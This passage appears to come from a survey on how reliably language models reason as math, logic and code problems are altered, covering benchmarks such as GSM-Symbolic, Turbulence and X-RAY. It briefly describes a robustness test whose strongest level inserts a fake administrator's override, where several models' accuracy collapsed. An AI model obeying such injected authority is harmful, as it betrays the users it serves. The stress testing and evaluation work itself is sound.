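The graph's forecasts are also worse on average than always predicting 50%, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The graph's average losses are 0.85 and 0.97, and it does better than the 50% baseline in only four of the ten clusters. This comparison assumes natural logarithms, which the match with 23.03 supports.

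The results are more encouraging in two clusters. Half the intermediate algebra problems ended in success, so a forecaster that gave them all the same probability would have a loss of at least 0.69. The graph's loss was 0.30. In precalculus the corresponding minimum was 0.66 and the graph's loss was 0.43. In both clusters, the forecaster using the graph must have distinguished some likely successes from likely failures. The baseline forecaster's losses were 0.75 and 0.79, which suggests that the graph helped, although the samples are small.

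Forecasts can also have poor probabilities and still rank problems usefully. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) examined a model's forecasts of whether it would resolve each of 87 open conjectures. The forecasts averaged 62%, but the model resolved only 10% of the conjectures. The forecasts' mean squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Even so, a conjecture the model resolved had a higher forecast than one it didn't about 71% of the time. A ranking measure like this would make TRUE's results easier to interpret.

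Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied graphs of reasoning steps on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They measured confidence by how often ten sampled answers agreed. With an ordinary chain of thought, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 76.6% of the time. Adding the correct step graph to the prompt left that figure almost unchanged, at 76.4%. It rose to 79.5% when they used the graph to calculate confidence, by sampling the answer to each step given the answers to the steps before it and combining the frequencies.

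TRUE's forecaster receives the graph in its prompt, and using a graph this way barely helped in Liu and colleagues' study. The comparison isn't exact, because TRUE's graph also includes results from variants, while the graph in that study only showed how the steps depend on one another.

### Do the variants represent the other problems?

The table doesn't support Yang's claim that success on the variants closely tracks success on the test problems. The average absolute gap between the two success rates is about 22 percentage points on MATH and 25 on MMLU-CF. In economics, the model succeeded on all the variants but only 40% of the test problems. The two rates tend to rise together across the five MATH clusters (correlation 0.74), but not across the MMLU-CF clusters (−0.39).

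The samples are probably too small for a firm conclusion. Every success rate on the variants is a multiple of one sixth, allowing for rounding, which suggests six versions per cluster, perhaps an anchor and five variants. If each version has a 65% chance of success, a rate based on six has a standard error of 19 points. Chance could therefore produce gaps about as large as the reported averages even if the variants represented the test problems perfectly.

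Economics is harder to explain this way. The MMLU-CF test rates are all multiples of one twentieth, which suggests 20 problems per cluster. If the model were equally good at variants and test problems, it would get six out of six variants and eight out of 20 test problems right only about 1% of the time. But the chance of a result this unlikely in at least one of ten clusters is about 12%.

The graph may also fail to predict results on the test problems, because its variants all come from one anchor, while the test problems are separate questions on a similar topic. A model may solve that anchor however its details change, yet fail on other economics questions that require different knowledge. Failing to predict those results would limit what we can infer from the graph about a class of problems, but the graph could still describe the anchor's own neighbourhood well.

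### How much reasoning the graph covers

A second test matched the steps in solutions to the nodes of the graph under three strengths of change, which Yang calls mild, moderate and aggressive. These names put the changes in order but don't measure how far each one is from the anchor.

| Dataset and strength | Nodes | Edges | Steps covered, variants (%) | Steps covered, reference solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
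| MATH, mild | 9 | 35 | 51.9 | 34.8 |
| MATH, moderate | 10 | 35 | 74.2 | 62.9 |
| MATH, aggressive | 13 | 31 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| MMLU-CF, mild | 18 | 29 | 50.8 | 48.3 |
| MMLU-CF, moderate | 23 | 30 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| MMLU-CF, aggressive | 26 | 32 | 66.6 | 61.3 |

Stronger changes may bring out more of the reasoning that a type of problem needs. But they also add nodes to the graph, and each extra node is another chance to match a step. The measure doesn't penalize irrelevant nodes or vague ones such as "calculate the result", which would match almost any solution. Graph size can't fully explain the rise in coverage, because coverage on MATH rose by 22 points when the graph gained a single node, and the larger MMLU-CF graphs cover less. Comparing each graph with one of equal size from an unrelated cluster would show how much of the coverage comes from easy matches.

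The number of edges raises another doubt. A directed acyclic graph with nine nodes can have at most 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 edges, and the mild MATH graph has 35. If the figures describe a single graph, nearly every step depends directly on every earlier one, so the edges add little information beyond the order of the steps. Real solutions rarely have this structure. For example, someone who works out the total number of muffins and then subtracts those sold no longer needs the number of trays.

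Liu and colleagues treat an edge that skips over a needed step as an error. They asked nine models to build step graphs from a question and its source paragraphs, then compared the graphs with human-designed decompositions. The models recovered between 34% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 89% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the dependencies. The task was harder for questions that needed more steps; for Llama 3.1 70B, recovery fell from 78% on two-step questions to 34% on four-step ones. Some questions have more than one valid decomposition, so part of the shortfall may come from valid alternatives.

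### Finding the failing step, but not the boundary

A step graph's main advantage over a success rate is that it can locate a weakness. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they supplied the correct graph. Among questions that Llama 3.1 70B got wrong, the step with the lowest confidence was the first wrong step 70% of the time. However, about half the questions in the dataset take only two steps, so picking a step at random would often be right too.

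A step graph doesn't show the boundary of the correct region, although Yang calls it a "feasible-region" graph, because its nodes are steps and the correct region is a set of problem versions. In the muffin example, the failed version was the only one to say "customers buy", and it also had the largest total, 72. The wording could have caused the error, or the model could fail whenever the total exceeds 60. The graph is the same in both cases, with a weight of 0.8 on the subtraction, but the correct regions are very different. Telling the two cases apart requires changing the wording and the numbers separately and recording which versions fail, for instance as a number increases.

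Chance is a third possible explanation, since the model might occasionally add instead of subtract on any version. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) builds a graph that could help detect this. The paper samples several chains of thought for one unchanged problem, merges beginnings that are similar enough, and labels each endpoint as correct, a near miss or a failure. Because the problem stays the same, all the branching comes from run-to-run variation. If the mistaken addition appeared there about as often as it does across the variants, there would be no reason to attribute it to the changes in the problem.

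### Failures that recur across problems

TRUE's last component looks for features that cause errors across a cluster. A language model compares wrong solutions with reference solutions and proposes failure modes, such as confusion over percentages. The method then adds these features to problems the tested model had solved and removes them from problems it had failed.

Because several features can appear together, Yang divides their combined effect among them using Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose accuracy is 90% with neither of two features, 70% with percentages, 80% with unit conversions and 50% with both. Adding percentages first lowers accuracy by 20 points, and adding them second lowers it by 30, so their share of the loss is 25 points. The share for unit conversions is 15, and the two shares add up to the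 full loss of 40.

In the first version of the paper, the largest values for GPT-4o-mini were 0.35, for both date calculations and miscounting items in a BBH cluster on space and time. The value for percentage confusion in a GSM8K cluster was 0.22. These values don't separate a specific weakness from general difficulty, since adding a percentage to a problem can make it harder for anyone.

The list of failure modes also depends on which problems are in the sample. Yang repeated the analysis on samples of different sizes and measured the overlap between the resulting lists as the number of shared modes divided by the number of distinct modes. For multi-step arithmetic, the overlap rose from 0.25 with five problems to 0.59 with 40. Two lists of five modes that share four would score 0.67, so 40 problems didn't produce a stable list. The list was more stable for a BBH cluster on logical reasoning,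 where the overlap reached 0.89 with 20 problems.

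## How does correctness change as a problem is altered further?

Changing one feature of a problem in measured steps can show where a model's answers start to go wrong, which a step graph can't. Suppose three invented models solve Maya's problem with more and more trays, many times at each size, while the rest of the problem stays the same. Their success rates, in percent, are:

| Trays | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
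|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model T | 100 | 95 | 88 | 79 | 68 | 55 |
| Model U | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model V | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Model T's accuracy declines gradually. The midpoint between its results at 4 and 12 trays gives an estimate of 94% at 8 trays, close to the true 95%. Model U has a sharp transition. A straight line between its results at 12 and 24 trays gives estimates of 67% at 16 trays and 33% at 20, but the true rates are 100% and 0%. Model V has an isolated failure at 12 trays, which tests at 8 and 16 would miss. How much anyone can infer about untested versions therefore depends on the shape of the correct region, and studies of real models report all three shapes.

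### A ladder of severity

Golsefid made seven kinds of changes to 100 GSM8K problems, each at five levels, and tested o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini, a small open model, on the altered problems. Six of the changes leave the correct answer the same: new wording, typing noise, new layout, irrelevant sentences, on-topic padding ("context load") and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to decline or point out the fault.

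For the first five kinds, severity is one minus the character similarity between the variant and its anchor. A program measures it after a language model has written the variant, so a rewrite intended for level 3 counts as level 2 if it turns out milder. Conflicting instructions have a separate scale, from a mild "perhaps" or "consider" at level 1 to a fake administrator's override at level 5.

Two measures summarise the results. *Stability* is accuracy with each variant weighted by its severity:

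$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m_i$ is the severity of variant $i$. Suppose a model solves three variants of Maya's problem, with severities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, and fails a fourth with severity 0.60. Its accuracy is 75%, but its Stability is only 0.40. If it had failed the mildest variant instead, its accuracy would still be 75% and its Stability would be 0.95.

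The *Collapse Point* is the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the unaltered problems:

$$\text{CP} = \min\{k : \text{acc}(L_k) < 0.8 \times \text{acc}(L_0)\}.$$

A model that solves 90% of the unaltered problems has a threshold of 72%. If it scores 88%, 85%, 70%, 78% and 60% at levels 1 to 5, its Collapse Point is level 3, even though it scores above the threshold again at level 4.

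The table gives each model's Stability, with the Collapse Point in brackets where there was one. The first row is plain accuracy.

| Change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Wording | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 (level 2) |
| Layout | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 (level 1) | 0.73 |
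| Padding | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 (level 3) | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 (level 5) | 0.74 (level 5) | 0.69 (level 2) | 0.56 (level 4) |
| Unanswerable | 0.70 (level 3) | 0.66 (level 3) | 0.71 (level 3) | 0.77 (level 5) |

o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash did not collapse at any level of new wording, noise, layout or added context. The threshold alone would allow o4-mini to drop from 98% to 79% at some level without a collapse, but its Stability of 0.97 or more on these changes leaves little room for such losses. The weaker models failed in different places. gpt-4o-mini lost accuracy when the problem contained extra text, while phi4-mini handled extra text about as well as the original problems and failed on typing noise instead. Since gpt-4o-mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences, the ladder is too coarse to show how little irrelevant text it takes.

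Pooled over all seven kinds of change, accuracy drops sharply at level 5, from 98% on the unaltered problems to 65% for o4-mini and from 94% to 46% for gemini-2.5-flash. Level 5 includes unanswerable questions built on an impossible premise, so this drop is not evidence that the models' reasoning becomes unstable when the meaning stays the same. A model should reject the premise, but o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini usually did the arithmetic and gave a number, and they scored only 7% to 8% on these questions. If 30% of the level 5 tests were of this kind, and a model scored 7% on them and 95% on everything else, its accuracy at that level would be 69%.

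Level 5 also contains the strongest conflicting instructions, and the accuracy of both o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash collapsed on them. I doubt we can learn much about reasoning from these failures either, since a model could solve the problem correctly and then obey the fake administrator.

The five levels of the unanswerable questions are types of fault, such as missing information (level 1), a value nobody can know yet (level 3) and an impossible premise (level 5), rather than amounts of change. The models recognised missing information 92% to 95% of the time, so their "collapse at level 3" means they had trouble with a particular type of question, not with a certain distance from the anchor.

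Character similarity is a questionable measure of severity even for the other changes, because it ignores meaning, as the swap of "sells" for "buys" showed earlier. For added context, it mostly measures length. Adding 117 characters of chatter to Maya's 117-character problem gives a severity of 0.33, whatever the chatter is about. Golsefid also sets different level boundaries for each kind of change, so level 3 noise and level 3 padding are not equally severe.

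A smooth curve averaged over 100 problems can also hide abrupt changes on individual ones. Suppose each problem has its own breaking point, and the model is always right before it and always wrong after it. If the breaking points are spread evenly along the axis, average accuracy falls in a straight line. A researcher could use that line to predict how many problems the model will solve at an intermediate level, but not whether it will solve a particular one. Golsefid ran each variant once, so the results can't show which problems have a sharp boundary and which have a gradual one.

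### Sharp transitions in logic puzzles

Logic puzzles allow finer control, because a program can set their structure exactly and a conventional solver can check every answer. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used 2-SAT problems. Each rule in such a problem requires at least one of two statements to be true, and the solver must decide whether all the rules can hold together. Here is a small one in one of the study's wordings:

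1. Door 1 is closed or door 2 is closed.
2. Door 2 is open or door 3 is open.
3. Door 3 is closed or door 1 is closed.
4. Door 1 is open or door 4 is open.
5. Door 4 is closed or door 5 is closed.
6. Door 5 is open or door 1 is open.

If door 1 is open, rule 1 closes door 2, rule 2 opens door 3 and rule 3 closes door 1, which is a contradiction. If door 1 is closed, rules 4, 5 and 6 force it open. The puzzle therefore has no solution. A 2-SAT problem is unsolvable exactly when some statement implies its opposite and the opposite implies the statement, so researchers can make the puzzle harder by lengthening the chain of implications.

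The study has five generators, programs that produce families of puzzles:

- Cycles are unsolvable puzzles like the one above.
- Equivalences make each door match, or be the opposite of, one of a few doors that can be set freely.
- Backbones force some doors into the same state in every solution and leave easy rules for the rest.
- Bridges combine a group of rules that favours open doors with a group that favours closed ones, and link the two by a single rule.
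- Copies repeat a whole puzzle with new names.

The researchers tested seven public models. For each setting, they generated ten puzzles and wrote each one in six fixed wordings, about subjects such as doors, teams and party guests. The table shows how often, in percent, the models recognised that a cycle has no solution, by number of rules. The last column gives the share of each model's responses that were cut off at the length limit, which the study counts as wrong.

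| Model | 5 rules | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.7 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 98.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 | 65.0 | 51.7 | 3.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 98.3 | 96.7 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 3.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 83.3 | 83.3 | 41.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.0 | 75.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.5 |
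| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus's accuracy fell most steeply, but partly because some of its responses were unfinished. Llama scored low because it tended to call puzzles solvable, including 88% of the unsolvable ones. GPT-OSS-120B is the clearest case of a real transition, since it finished every response. If it had a constant small chance of error on each rule, its 93.3% accuracy at 20 rules would imply about 84% at 50. It scored 56.7%, so the difficulty grew faster than the number of rules.

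Accuracy could fall suddenly at 25 rules or steadily from 20 to 50. If it only declines as puzzles get longer, a researcher can find out which by testing the middle of the range, keeping the half that contains the fall, and repeating. This narrows a range of 30 rules to a single rule in about five rounds.

That shortcut fails if accuracy drops and then recovers, as it did when Es-sebbani and colleagues kept the number of rules fixed and varied the structure. Bridge puzzles with 75 rules were hardest when the two groups of rules were about equal in size. They were easier when either group dominated, and a model can then do well by giving most doors the state that the larger group favours. Testing only the extremes would have suggested that the ratio hardly matters. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS-120B also did worse as the density of variables rose from low to intermediate, then improved at high densities,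 apparently because they switched to a different method.

Length is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzle families too. With 50 rules, GPT-OSS-120B correctly classified every backbone, bridge and equivalence puzzle as solvable. When it had to produce a solution, it succeeded on 98.3% of the backbone puzzles, 83.3% of the bridge puzzles and 8.3% of the equivalence puzzles. Where the boundary falls therefore depends on whether the test asks for a solution or only whether one exists. For equivalence puzzles, a yes-or-no test would put 50 rules well inside the correct region, while a test that asks for a solution would put the boundary much earlier, since success had already dropped to 46.7% at 15 rules.

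Transitions also occur at different problem sizes for different models. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) used 70 matched pairs of solvable and unsolvable 2-SAT problems at each of five sizes, from 5 to 50 variables. GPT-5 performed well at every size, deepseek-reasoner became unstable at 25 variables, and claude-opus-4 almost never got both problems in a pair right beyond 10. Like Llama, claude-opus-4 tended to call unsolvable problems solvable. Scoring by pairs reveals this habit because a model that always answers "solvable" gets half the problems right but no complete pairs.

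### Changing the puzzle but not its logic

The same study also tests whether the boundary moves when a problem's presentation changes but its answer doesn't. Shuffling the rules had a significant effect on every family tested. It helped with equivalences, perhaps because long runs of related rules had led models to commit early to a wrong pattern. Moving only the linking rule in a bridge puzzle had no significant effect, possibly because models often restated the rules as an unordered list before solving.

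Adding irrelevant rules about extra doors made the solvable puzzles harder, even when the original rules stayed the same. But an equivalence puzzle with 20 real rules and 30 irrelevant ones could be easier than one with 50 real rules. Total length therefore combines the work a puzzle requires with the material a model must ignore, which affect difficulty differently.

A 50-rule backbone puzzle repeated under new names was about as hard for the models as one with 50 entirely different rules added. A solver could reuse its first solution for the copy, but the models rarely did so in their written reasoning.

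The six fixed wordings gave similar results. When a language model instead turned each rule into a short passage of a detective, spy or heist story, accuracy fell by about 25 points. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra narrative, which makes the rules harder to extract. A model checked each passage by recovering the rule from it, and 95.4% passed at the first attempt. But if even 1% of the accepted passages misstated their rule, about 40% of 50-rule puzzles would contain at least one error. Some of the drop could therefore come from misstated rules, although the story format probably does make the puzzles harder.

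### Failures inside a solved family

Programming questions are useful for finding isolated failures, because changing a number often leaves the program just as easy to write. In one template, the task is to write a function that adds up the even integers in a list from index $p_1$ to index $p_2$, including both ends. The solution for indices 1 to 8 differs from the one for 100 to 200 only in the two numbers, so it would be odd for a model to solve the first question and fail the second.

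In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson built a benchmark called Turbulence from 60 such templates, with 100 versions of each. They collected 1.32 million responses from 22 models, five per model for each question at each of two temperature settings. A program counts as correct if it runs, passes a fixed set of tests and agrees with a reference solution on random inputs.

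Five responses per version help to separate a real gap from chance. Honarvar and colleagues report three scores: the share of all responses that are correct, the share of versions solved at least once, and the share solved every time. Here are two invented models on four versions of a question:

| Model | Correct responses out of five, by version | All responses | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
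|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5, 5, 5, 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| X | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 75% | 100% | 0% |

Model W has an isolated failure on the fourth version, while Model X is unreliable everywhere.

All 22 models showed deficiencies. They solved every version of the problem in some families and none in others, but in a large share of families they solved only some versions. In some of these cases, a model solved most versions but failed for particular values. Setting the temperature to 0 made some models more consistently correct but had little effect on overall accuracy, so sampling noise can't explain all the failures. The models date from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

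Some gaps in a family can have an identifiable cause. One Turbulence question asks for all list elements between index 0 and index 1, excluding both. There are none, so the correct function always returns an empty list. Honarvar and colleagues included such edge cases deliberately, and a model that fails one may have been confused by the strange request, even though only the numbers changed. Faulty questions can also create gaps. When two experienced programmers tried one version of every template, their answers led the researchers to reword ten templates and correct the tests for another ten.

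A real isolated failure shows that correct answers at two values don't guarantee a correct answer between them, however close the two values are. For example, a model that answers correctly for lists ending at index 199 and index 201 may still fail at 200. A researcher who needs to know about a specific value has to test it, but a random sample can still bound how common such failures are across the whole problem family.

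### Maps with more than one axis

*X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) maps accuracy over several measures of a problem's structure at once. A language model translates each problem into formal code, and the system changes the code in controlled ways. Solvers check that every new problem has exactly one answer before the tested model receives it. The eight tested models include GPT-5, o4-mini and GPT-4o.

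One of the paper's examples shows that a sweep can turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. Someone has exactly 20 stamps, each worth 1 cent or 5 cents, and must be able to make every amount from 1 cent up to some limit. The task is to find the smallest possible number of 5-cent stamps. With $k$ of them, the collection is worth $20 + 4k$ cents, and it must include at least four 1-cent stamps to make 4 cents. For a limit of 60 the answer is 10, and for 84 it is 16. For 85 no collection works, because it would need seventeen 5-cent stamps, leaving only three 1-cent stamps. The paper's example has a limit of 100, so it has no solution as printed. The solver check should keep such problems out of the test set, but a sweep without it would record a model's sensible objection as a failure.

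Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. *Refinement* adds a condition that rules out some solutions, while *restructuring* changes how the parts of the problem depend on one another, for example by adding a third stamp value. They report that models perform fairly well under refinement but that performance drops sharply under restructuring. In the stamp problem, the region of correct answers shrank as more quantities varied, and shrank faster for GPT-4o than for o4-mini.

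Their example of refinement shows why the comparison is difficult. The original problem is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7, of which there are 28. The refined version also requires the sum of the digits to be prime. Since any multiple of 3 has a digit sum divisible by 3, the sum must be 3, and the only such number is 3. The extra condition makes the problem easier by allowing this shortcut. The experiment also uses other divisors, for which the shortcut may not exist, but the example shows that adding a condition can change the best method. The stamp and digit problems also differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of restructuring.

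On larger sets of problems, accuracy fell substantially after the controlled changes. The table gives the percentage correct before and after the changes for five of the models.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4 → 80.0 | 99.7 → 72.6 | 76.4 → 69.9 | 79.6 → 72.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.7 → 80.5 | 98.7 → 69.1 | 79.6 → 69.4 | 80.2 → 75.8 |
| QwQ | 98.6 → 78.0 | 97.0 → 56.8 | 79.2 → 60.6 | 83.7 → 74.7 |
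| GPT-4o | 97.4 → 66.3 | 85.2 → 57.0 | 76.1 → 43.8 | 81.4 → 43.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 98.1 → 71.3 | 85.4 → 60.9 | 88.9 → 45.5 | 89.7 → 49.2 |

Many of the changes make problems harder on purpose, so these drops combine instability with ordinary difficulty, as the hard variants in *MATH-Perturb* do.

Each map is a grid whose axes are drawn from four measures of the formal version of a problem: reasoning depth, expression complexity, number of possible states and execution time. The colour of a cell shows the model's accuracy there. According to Gao and colleagues, accuracy usually holds up when either depth or complexity rises alone, but drops sharply when both rise. Tests that vary one measure at a time can therefore miss the drop. For example, if greater depth alone lowers accuracy from 100% to 80%, and greater complexity alone does the same, adding the two losses predicts 60% when both are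 high, but the actual accuracy could be far lower. Measuring it requires problems that are high in both depth and complexity, which are scarce.

The maps don't fit the averages in the table well. Gao and colleagues describe the GSM8K maps as almost uniformly near the ceiling, yet the averages after the changes range from 66% to 81%. They also say that Claude 3.5 rivals GPT-5 on physics, but it is 24 points behind in the table. Without an explanation for these mismatches, the maps are weak evidence about where a particular model's correctness drops sharply.

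Some maps also look like checkerboards, with high and low accuracy in neighbouring cells. The pattern is strongest for QwQ and milder for o4-mini, and it is worst on physics. Gao and colleagues interpret it as brittleness, meaning that some combinations of structure happen to suit how a model tends to reason while nearby ones don't. If so, these gaps are like those in Turbulence, but they appear in newer models and along two axes.

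Chance could produce the same pattern if the cells contain few problems. If two cells each had ten problems and a true accuracy of 70%, their measured accuracies would differ 46% of the time by at least 20 points. Chance would also produce fewer contrasts on GSM8K, since accuracy near 100% leaves little room for variation. Chance is a weaker explanation for why GPT-5's maps are smoother than o4-mini's on physics, where the two models' averages are almost equal. Repeating the test with new problems in the same cells could show whether the gaps are real, because real gaps would stay in the same cells while those due to chance would move.

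## What does instability say about reasoning benchmarks?

A model that scores 95% on GSM8K may be able to solve almost any school word problem of that kind, or it may do well only on the published ones. In the second case, its accuracy should fall on variants of those problems. Several studies report such falls but disagree about the cause, which can be memorised test problems, reliance on surface cues, variants that are harder than the originals, or chance.

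### GSM-Symbolic and its drop

In the best-known of these studies, from October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on their 5,000 template problems. They divided the problems into 50 sets of 100, with one instance of every template in each set. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives accuracy after the researchers added an irrelevant clause.

| Model | 100 originals (%) | Variants, average of 50 sets (%) | Standard deviation between sets | With irrelevant clause (%) |
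|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 77.4 |

Between its worst and best sets, Gemma2-9B's accuracy varied by more than 12 points and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted 21 of the 25 models as doing better on the originals than on a typical set of variants. Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more and increased the spread. The researchers suggested that some test problems had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that the models reproduce reasoning steps from training instead of reasoning logically.

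### Is the drop larger than chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that several of these findings are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a one-sample t-test, which treats the score on the 100 originals as exact, although 100 problems give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. By that test, Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is more than 12 standard errors. Ivanova and colleagues preferred a two-sample test, which allows for error in both scores. By this second test, the same drop is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, while Gemma2-9B's larger drop is still significant at about 2.3.

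The spread between sets needs no special explanation either. If Gemma2-9B had an independent 79.1% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.791 \times 0.209}{100}} \approx 0.041,$$

or 4.1 points. The observed figure was 3.0.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this model of chance is the wrong standard for a reasoner. They argued that whether someone solves a problem should depend on whether they understand it, not on the names in it, so a score over 100 problems should hardly vary when the names change. They showed that Gemma2-9B sometimes solved a problem but failed it after the names were changed. They also conceded that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly.

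The two sides are answering different questions, and the published figures support part of each answer. If Gemma2-9B had solved every instance of some templates and no instance of the others, it would have had the same score on all 50 sets. Its scores actually had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which implies an average variance within templates of about 100 × 0.03² = 0.09, or 54% of the total variance of 0.165. The model was therefore unstable within templates. This doesn't show that its GSM8K score was inflated, since a model can be just as unstable around an average that matches its score on the original problems.

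The agreement among 21 models is also weaker evidence of inflation than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than a typical instance, nearly every model would show a drop. The published table may also contain copying errors, since it gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B the same score on the variants, 74.6%, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals.

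Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open models with a method that takes the shared templates into account. They modelled the odds of a correct answer as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{variant} + u_{\text{template}},$$

where "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for an altered version, and $u$ lets each template have its own difficulty. To find the margin of error for $\beta_1$, they resampled whole templates 2,000 times. The change in accuracy was significant for eight of the 20 models. About one in 20 would pass by chance alone, so eight is probably too many to be all noise, although shared problems make false positives likely to come in groups.

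Długosz and colleagues then added the digit load described earlier to the equation, because GSM-Symbolic's numbers tend to be larger than GSM8K's. For four of the eight models, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant. Phi-2 seemed to have trouble mainly with arithmetic, since its drop disappeared when it wrote a program and let a computer do the calculation. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

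A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that a model was stable. With only 100 original problems and a standard deviation of 3 points, a drop has to reach about 6 points to be significant, so many of the other 12 models could have lost several points. Detecting smaller drops would require more original problems rather than more instances of the same ones.

### When is a clause really irrelevant?

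The losses in the last column of the table are too large to be due to chance, with even GPT-4o's score falling by about 32 points. The disagreement here is about whether the added clauses were really irrelevant.

Some wrong answers clearly come from using an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year. When Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved instances of the same problem in the prompt, all without the extra clause, accuracy stayed about as low as before for most of the models they showed.

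*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) attributes most of the loss to ambiguous clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their dataset with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, which gave 945 usable problems. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 together reproduced the large losses. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 problems. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

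GPT-4o is the most informative case because the replication used the snapshot that was current when GSM-Symbolic appeared. If this older model also stays accurate with the filtered clauses, the recovery in accuracy comes from the choice of clauses, not from progress in models since 2024.

However, the filter could remove exactly the problems that would expose the tested models' weaknesses, if GPT-5.5 finds the same clauses confusing. One rejected clause mentions that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season. A careful reader would probably ignore that, just as Liam's bill doesn't depend on last year's prices. Claude Opus also audited the clauses and kept 36%, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. They agreed only a little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's filter. The sample of 117 is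 also small enough to hide a true loss of 3 or 4 points.

The original drop probably combined real errors like o1-preview's with reasonable readings of unclear questions, but the proportions are unknown. Finding them would require having people solve the problems without seeing the answer key, and counting a clause as irrelevant only if most of them ignore it.

### Newer models on changed numbers

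The average drop on GSM-Symbolic has been small for at least one newer model. In Kutakh's comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points with chain of thought.

*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger drops in accuracy. Its variants come from ReasonAgain, a dataset that changes the numbers in GSM8K and MATH problems but keeps the program that solves them. The dataset has 6,701 variants of 1,121 GSM8K problems and 1,513 variants of 268 MATH problems. The models wrote either a chain of thought or a program for a computer to run. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the originals, then on the variants.

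| Model | GSM8K, chain of thought | GSM8K, program | MATH, chain of thought | MATH, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 → 72.5 | 88.9 → 75.7 | 84.8 → 52.5 | 81.9 → 59.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0 → 81.1 | 97.0 → 83.5 | 99.9 → 71.5 | 94.4 → 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3 → 72.6 | 94.6 → 80.1 | 99.9 → 71.8 | 93.7 → 64.3 |
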